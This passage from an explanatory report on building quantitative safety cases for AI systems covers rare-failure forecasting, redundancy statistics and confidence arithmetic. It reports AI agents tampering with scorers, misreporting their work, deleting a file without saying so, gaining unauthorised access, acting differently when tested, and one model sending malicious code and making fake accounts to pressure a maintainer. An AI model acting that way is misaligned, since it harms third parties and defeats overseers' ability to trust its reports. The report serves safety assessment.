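|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^-6 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-4 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 × 10^-3 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 × 10^-2 | Forecast |

A developer might see no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts, yet forecast that 100,000 prompts would include one that draws a harmful answer in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

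Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast the worst prompt in 90,000 from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, 72% were. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

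Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller experiment with complete answers also gave good forecasts. The researchers made similar forecasts of how often a model would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of requests, but confirming that would require generating the requests. Like Levy and Perl's bell curve, the line extends into a region where there are no samples. It also depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set could change it. Jones and colleagues assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompt after release as were used in the test, and that attackers would not adapt to the model. Such a forecast can give a developer reason to delay a release,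 but it is not an upper bound on the risk.

Later work has made rare failures cheaper to measure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and correct for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance from the real model and a 1 in 10 chance from the altered one. It will appear about 50 times in 500 altered answers. Each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is

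50 × 0.001 / 500 = 10^-4.

Five hundred answers from the real model would probably contain no failures. The method needs access to the model's internals, and it can badly underestimate the risk if the altered version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the real model gives. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question in ordinary ways could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

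*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten chances make 10^-9. But the estimates cover only the chance that a tiny transformer, with one, two or four layers, would produce a particular token (a word or part of one). Some earlier methods found no input that triggered the rarest tokens and wrongly estimated their probability as zero, which would look like perfect reliability in a safety case.

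### Cheating and deception

Gray Swan's cheating test gives agents ordinary tasks that they can appear to complete by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

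| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking is clearer than the exact rates. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even a model that never cheated in 125 runs, five for each scenario, would have an upper bound of 2.4%. For unfamiliar kinds of task, the upper bound would be higher, about 12% with 25 independent scenarios, because we learn little about one scenario by repeating another.

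Measured rates also depend on how hard the testers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not warned against cheating, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved it. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of one set of logs and 3.4% of another set of successes. Stern instructions reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more.

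NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures include only the cases its tool detected, and that the tool may miss others. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds for the same reason. Asking models about their cheating is no substitute for detecting it. When AISI asked five leading models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

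*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes building detectable shortcuts into benchmark tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. The program can reliably count uses of those shortcuts, but the agent may find others that nobody planned.

A cheating rate measured on agents working alone can also be far too low for a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

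If each of 256 agents had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. The rest might then copy it, which would be a common-cause failure if the agents were supposed to check one another's work.

### How many trials gave the model a chance to fail

A failure count means little unless we know how many trials gave the model an opportunity to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another set of incidents, from tests in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards switched off.

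| Records searched | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 8 × 10^-9 |
| 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests with possible internet access | 3 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 43 AISI test runs of Mythos 5 | 9 | 21% |

The incidents are not identical, since the last row includes any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations. Even so, the first rate would be misleading evidence of extreme reliability. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and all four incidents occurred in tests built by one company. Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts.

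### Why representative trials are hard to get

The main difficulty in running 3 million trials is making them resemble future use. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since 10,000 agents could finish the trials in about two days if each task took ten minutes.

Users adapt to a model. Attackers study its refusals and invent methods that were not in the test, while honest users give a more capable model harder and longer tasks. Developers also replace models every few months, and a rate measured on one version doesn't carry over to the next. For example, Gray Swan found cheating in 14.1% of runs with Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

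Some models also notice when they are being tested. In the worst of AISI's test runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. After the July 2026 incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined how widespread this kind of misconduct was.

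The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated in 89% of runs |
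| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Often ran out of working memory |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated that its tools' results were fabricated in 24% of runs |
| Opus 5 | 1% | More aware of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | More aware of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | More aware of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Stopped mainly because of practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer Anthropic models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. Recognising a test can also bias the result the other way, since a model may attack only because it has concluded that its target is simulated. GPT-5.5's score of zero is also weak evidence, because the model might attack if doing so were easier. Even without these problems, seeing no attacks in 100 independent scenarios would only support an upper bound of about 3% on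 the attack rate.

Good answers to direct questions don't guarantee good behavior either. The researchers added 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and then replayed the July incident with simulated tools. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. These results are a reason for caution about forecasts based on multiple-choice questions, including the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

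*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect of awareness more directly in a small experiment. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. In other tests, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice first took the recorded cases of cheating for grading errors, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

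A large sample of clean trials can be much less informative if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. Then only 30,000 of 3 million clean trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that case rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. To claim the lower rate, the developer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or good evidence that it behaves the same in both.

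### Lacking a dangerous capability

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a claim about the most a determined person could get from it. Evaluators therefore switch off the safeguards and look for a single success. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such test, on a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, while GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12.

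A run of failures is weak evidence that a model can never succeed. A model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a 22% chance of success per try. If the true chance were 1%, an attacker with 500 independent tries would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools, more computing time or further training could also raise the chance of success per try, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately fail it.

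A safety margin makes the claim stronger. If a model fails at tasks that are necessary for an attack but much easier than the attack itself, even with expert help and extra training, small improvements are unlikely to make the attack possible. The margin doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely it is that the evaluators overlooked a better method.

A model's design can sometimes rule out a capability altogether. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP can't write malicious code because they can only choose from a fixed set of labels. General-purpose models have no such limit, and a claim that they lack a capability can quickly become outdated. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and by December a newer OpenAI model could do what Sol could not.

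### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability tools try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. If they gave a complete account of how the model makes decisions, researchers could look for the causes of failures before they happen instead of counting failures afterwards. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby considered such a complete understanding of a learned component infeasible.

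A cheating detector would be less ambitious than a complete account, but engineers would still have to count its mistakes. If a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, the detector could miss no more than one case in 8,000 to keep undetected cheating to one in a million runs. To demonstrate that, engineers would have to test the detector on about 24,000 known cases of cheating without a miss, and those cases would have to resemble the cheating that happens in real use.

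In the July incident, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that its targets were simulated. If its internal activity matched those arguments, a detector that looked for an intention to deceive might find none.

The tools can already help assessors interpret test results. Anthropic used them to look for cases where a model internally treated an audit as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

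An assessor could exclude the affected transcripts. If 43% of 3 million failure-free trials were affected, the remaining 1.7 million would support a bound of about 1.8 in a million. This correction is small, but it is valid only if the tools find nearly every affected trial and the remaining ones still represent real use.

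## Combining layers and doubts into one safety case

A safety case for an AI system has to combine very different evidence, such as a proof about a network gateway, a year of configuration scans and a cheating rate from a few hundred test runs. Each layer of protection against a harm can lower the risk, because the harm happens only if every layer fails. But each claim that a conclusion depends on adds doubt, since the conclusion is secure only if all of them are true. A mistake in calculating the combined risk or the combined doubt can change the final figure by a factor of a hundred or more.

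### Why layers rarely multiply

Suppose two protections each fail once in 10,000 uses. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million uses, or 10^-8. But suppose all the failures fall in the hardest 1% of situations, where each protection fails 1% of the time. Each still fails once in 10,000 uses overall. In a hard situation, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the joint figure is

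0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-6,

a hundred times worse than independence suggests.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a general model of this effect. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. A program picked at random has a failure probability p equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure probability is the average of θ². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

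chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

In the example, p² is 10^-8 and the variance is about 9.9 × 10^-7, so almost all the joint failures come from the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so programmers who never speak to each other will still write programs that fail on the same inputs.

The model also shows that voting does not help on inputs that most programmers get wrong. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, a majority of three versions is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single version. If one input in a million is that hard, the failure rate stays close to 10^-6 no matter how many versions vote.

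Using different development methods for each version makes joint failures less likely, according to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends the model. The benefit depends on how much the versions' hard situations overlap. Suppose a camera and a radar each have their own hardest 1% of situations, with the same failure rates as before, but only a tenth of the camera's hard situations are also hard for the radar. The joint failure rate falls to 10^-7. Using two cameras from different manufacturers would help much less, because fog is hard for both.

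Some events disable every layer at once, such as a power cut or an administrator switching off the wrong system. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. As with the freight train's obstacle detector, adding layers can't make the whole system fail less often than these failures occur.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

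The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

In the published counts, one version failed on an average of about 700 of the million tests, and a pair failed together on an average of about 13. In a system that fails only when both versions do, adding the second version would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 54. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 1,900. A second version was well worth having, but a safety case that assumed independence would have overstated the benefit by a factor of about 36.

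Many of the shared faults arose because programmers misunderstood the problem in the same way. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Students at different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

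Some supporters of the multi-version approach disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covered only one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that redundancy may improve reliability less than it would if versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

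### Language models as separate layers

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this. Developers also use one model to filter or monitor another. Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to this practice too, with θ as the share of language models that fail on an input. Two copies of one model barely count as separate layers, and even models from different companies may well tend to fail on the same inputs, because they learn from much of the same public text.

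A safety case that claims credit for a second model needs an estimate of how often that model fails on the inputs that defeated the first. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks. Testers run both on 100,000 attacks, and the first misses 1,000. If the second misses 10 of those, the filters look independent. If it misses 300, it has cut the number of successful attacks by a factor of about three, not 100. Each filter's own miss rate is 1% in both cases, so testing the filters separately would not distinguish them.

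This test needs more attacks as the first filter improves. By the 3/n rule, testers can show that the second filter misses at most 1% of the attacks that get past the first if it catches about 300 of them without a miss. If the first filter misses only one attack in 10,000, testers need about 3 million attacks to collect those 300. Even then, an attacker who can try attacks on both filters will keep the ones that get past both.

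### Adding up doubts

Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, all of them necessary, and an assessor is 99% confident in each. In the worst case, no two claims are false together, so the 1% chances of error add up to a 10% chance that at least one claim is false. The assessor can therefore guarantee only 90% confidence in the whole case. If the claims are independent, the figure is only slightly higher, at 0.99^10, or 90.4%.

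If a safety case needs ten claims to be true and the assessor is 99% confident in each, proving one of them raises the guaranteed confidence in the case only from 90% to 91%. The weakest claim matters far more. If the assessor is 60% confident in one claim and 99% confident in the other nine, the case supports between 51% and 60% confidence. Proving all nine would bring it to exactly 60%, because the case is unsound whenever the weak claim is false. A proof about a hypervisor therefore adds little confidence to a case that also needs the model to behave the same way in tests and in use.

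*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this arithmetic to part of a proposed safety case about cyberattacks. The case claimed that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Including the conditions attached to each step, the argument had seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the argument was only a small part of a full safety case.

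Simply adding up the doubts also makes a more thorough safety case look worse. If a team lists 100 necessary claims, each with 99% confidence, the doubts add up to 100% and the team can guarantee nothing. If the same team combined them into five vague claims and still assigned each 99% confidence, it could report 95% overall.

### Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, assessors first check that the claims at each step logically establish the next one. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. They estimate confidence numerically only after dealing with the defeaters.

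In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend simple sums or products for general use. Instead, they choose the formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. Their example has three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
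| All are needed, and their doubts may not overlap | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later claims | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
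| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

An assessor's choice of formula can therefore matter more than the confidence figures. The bottom row is the most tempting, but it depends on the kind of independence that Knight and Leveson found missing.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis provides 90%. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure of the independence, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This seems too low, since testing alone would give 95% even if the two methods overlapped completely. Giving 90% weight to independence and 10% to complete overlap yields about 99%.

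Averaging can overstate confidence. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby are 90%, 95% and 80% confident about three groups of hazards, and they weight each group by its share of the risk to get 90.5%. That figure is reasonable for one hazard drawn from the mix. But confidence that the system controls every hazard should be at most 80%, because that is the confidence for the weakest group. Critics have objected that averaging can hide one weak claim among nineteen strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the earlier check of the logic would have rejected the weak claim. That reply works for a claim with 10% confidence, but perhaps not for one with 80%.

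### Searching for defeaters

Barrett and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to a trial in which the developers argue that the system is safe and challengers argue that it isn't. The challengers should come first from the developers' own team, then from elsewhere in the company and finally from outside it. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

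*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. The claim in a safety case is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". The engineers might refute the defeater with weather data, or change the drone so that it turns back if this happens. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim and everything that rests on it count as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater or shows that the remaining risk is negligible.

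Finding no defeaters means little unless someone has searched for them thoroughly. After reviewing 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues concluded that the process is often ad hoc and poorly documented. They propose a standard card for each defeater, recording who raised it, why it matters, how the team dealt with it and what should prompt the team to reopen it. The last item is especially useful for AI, because a model update can bring back a problem that the team had fixed in an earlier version. So far they have tried the cards on two case studies.

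Barrett and colleagues also used language models in place of experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. Repeating these estimates is easier than reconvening a panel of experts. But if the models share errors, their agreement is weak evidence.

Some doubts cannot be estimated. A developer may rely on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack, but nobody can say how likely the monitor is to miss an attack that no one has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, by arguing in the safety case that people could contain the damage and recover.

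### A small case from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to claim that fewer than one hostile email in a million will make its AI agent leak customer data. All the figures here are invented.

1. **Layers.** Hostile emails trick the agent once in 1,000 times, and a separate filter on outgoing messages misses one leak in 1,000. Multiplying gives 10^-6, which seems to meet the target.
2. **Overlap.** The engineers collect 500 cases in which an email tricked the agent, and find that the filter missed 20 of the leaks, or 4%. The joint figure is therefore 10^-3 × 0.04 = 4 × 10^-5.
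3. **Doubts.** The figure depends on five claims: the test emails resemble real ones, the graders judged them correctly, data can't leave by another route, the tested version is the one in use, and nobody can switch off the filter. With 98% confidence in each, the company can guarantee 90% confidence in all five.
4. **The cost of being wrong.** If any of the claims is false, the assessors assume that one hostile email in 100 causes a leak.

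Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the last step, which works like Strigini's calculation for a new airliner. The overall risk is at most

0.9 × (4 × 10^-5) + 0.1 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-3.

The company can therefore defend a figure about a thousand times worse than the one it started with. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubts about the claims. A perfect filter would lower the total risk by less than 4%, while halving the doubt about each claim would cut it nearly in half.

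The company could also limit the harm if a claim is false. If the agent could open only one customer's record at a time, a leak would be just as likely but much less serious.

### What frontier developers claim

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The frameworks also define graded levels, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind calls Critical Capability Levels. These look like the SIL grades for industrial electronics, but a SIL grade sets a maximum failure rate, whereas the developers' levels describe dangerous capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. A model's level therefore does not measure how often its safeguards fail.

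Developers publish some failure rates. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A rate just under 1% would still be almost ten times the maximum for even the weak level of assurance, 10^-3. These rates were also measured in tests, not in real use.

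Most work on safety cases for frontier AI gives no overall figure. Feakins and colleagues say the vast majority of it is qualitative, with researchers reasoning about how likely a model is to misbehave. They accept this method as legitimate and object mainly to when developers make the argument.

### The critique of deployment-only cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI developers tend to focus their safety cases on the decision to release a finished model, and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. To show that an aircraft engine is safe, engineers cite their design decisions as well as its test results.

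A safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers log hazards throughout development. For each one, they would first try to eliminate it, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

AI developers choose the training data, the training methods and the people who can use the model, and they could record why. They may still have fewer design decisions to point to than engine designers do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Late testing will therefore always carry more weight for AI than for an engine.

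Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both methods change the same model, so one clever prompt may defeat them together. The safety case should count them as a single layer until tests show how often the second stops requests that get past the first.

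Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases more fundamentally. He thinks they encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is the purpose of a proper safety case. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since both object to a document written to justify a release.

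### When a number would be invented

Words and numbers can both mislead. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials used the phrase "fair chance", which people understood differently. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby use both examples to argue that numbers should have proper grounds and come after the argument has been checked.

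Even invented numbers can help engineers compare options. Bloomfield and Rushby modelled a testing process using probabilities they admit were "plucked from the air". In the model, a faulty program had a 33% chance of passing its tests, largely because the method for judging the results was poor. Requiring a specification that was easy to test cut the chance to 13%. Engineers could reasonably conclude from this that they should examine how they judge test results.

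Multiplying a measured number by a guessed one gives a misleading result. If a filter has a measured miss rate of 10^-3 and an assessor guesses that a monitor would miss one leak in 1,000, the product of 10^-6 looks like a measurement but is mostly a guess. The assessor would do better to report the 10^-3, describe how the monitor works and what could defeat it, and leave the monitor out of the calculation.

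A safety case can sometimes rely on a comparison instead. A government office that uses AI to assess bids for contracts may not know how often the AI is wrong, but could show that it makes no more mistakes than the officials who did the job before. Lee and colleagues note that many AI safety arguments take this form, and that nobody formally certified the human or automated systems used for comparison. The claim can also stop being true without warning if an outside company supplies the model and updates it.

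The safety case should cover doubts that nobody can measure or compare with a written argument and no figure. The total should then state what it excludes, for example "at most one leak in 1,000 hostile emails, not counting deliberate sabotage by staff". The person who approves the system can decide whether to accept the sabotage risk or pay for another safeguard.
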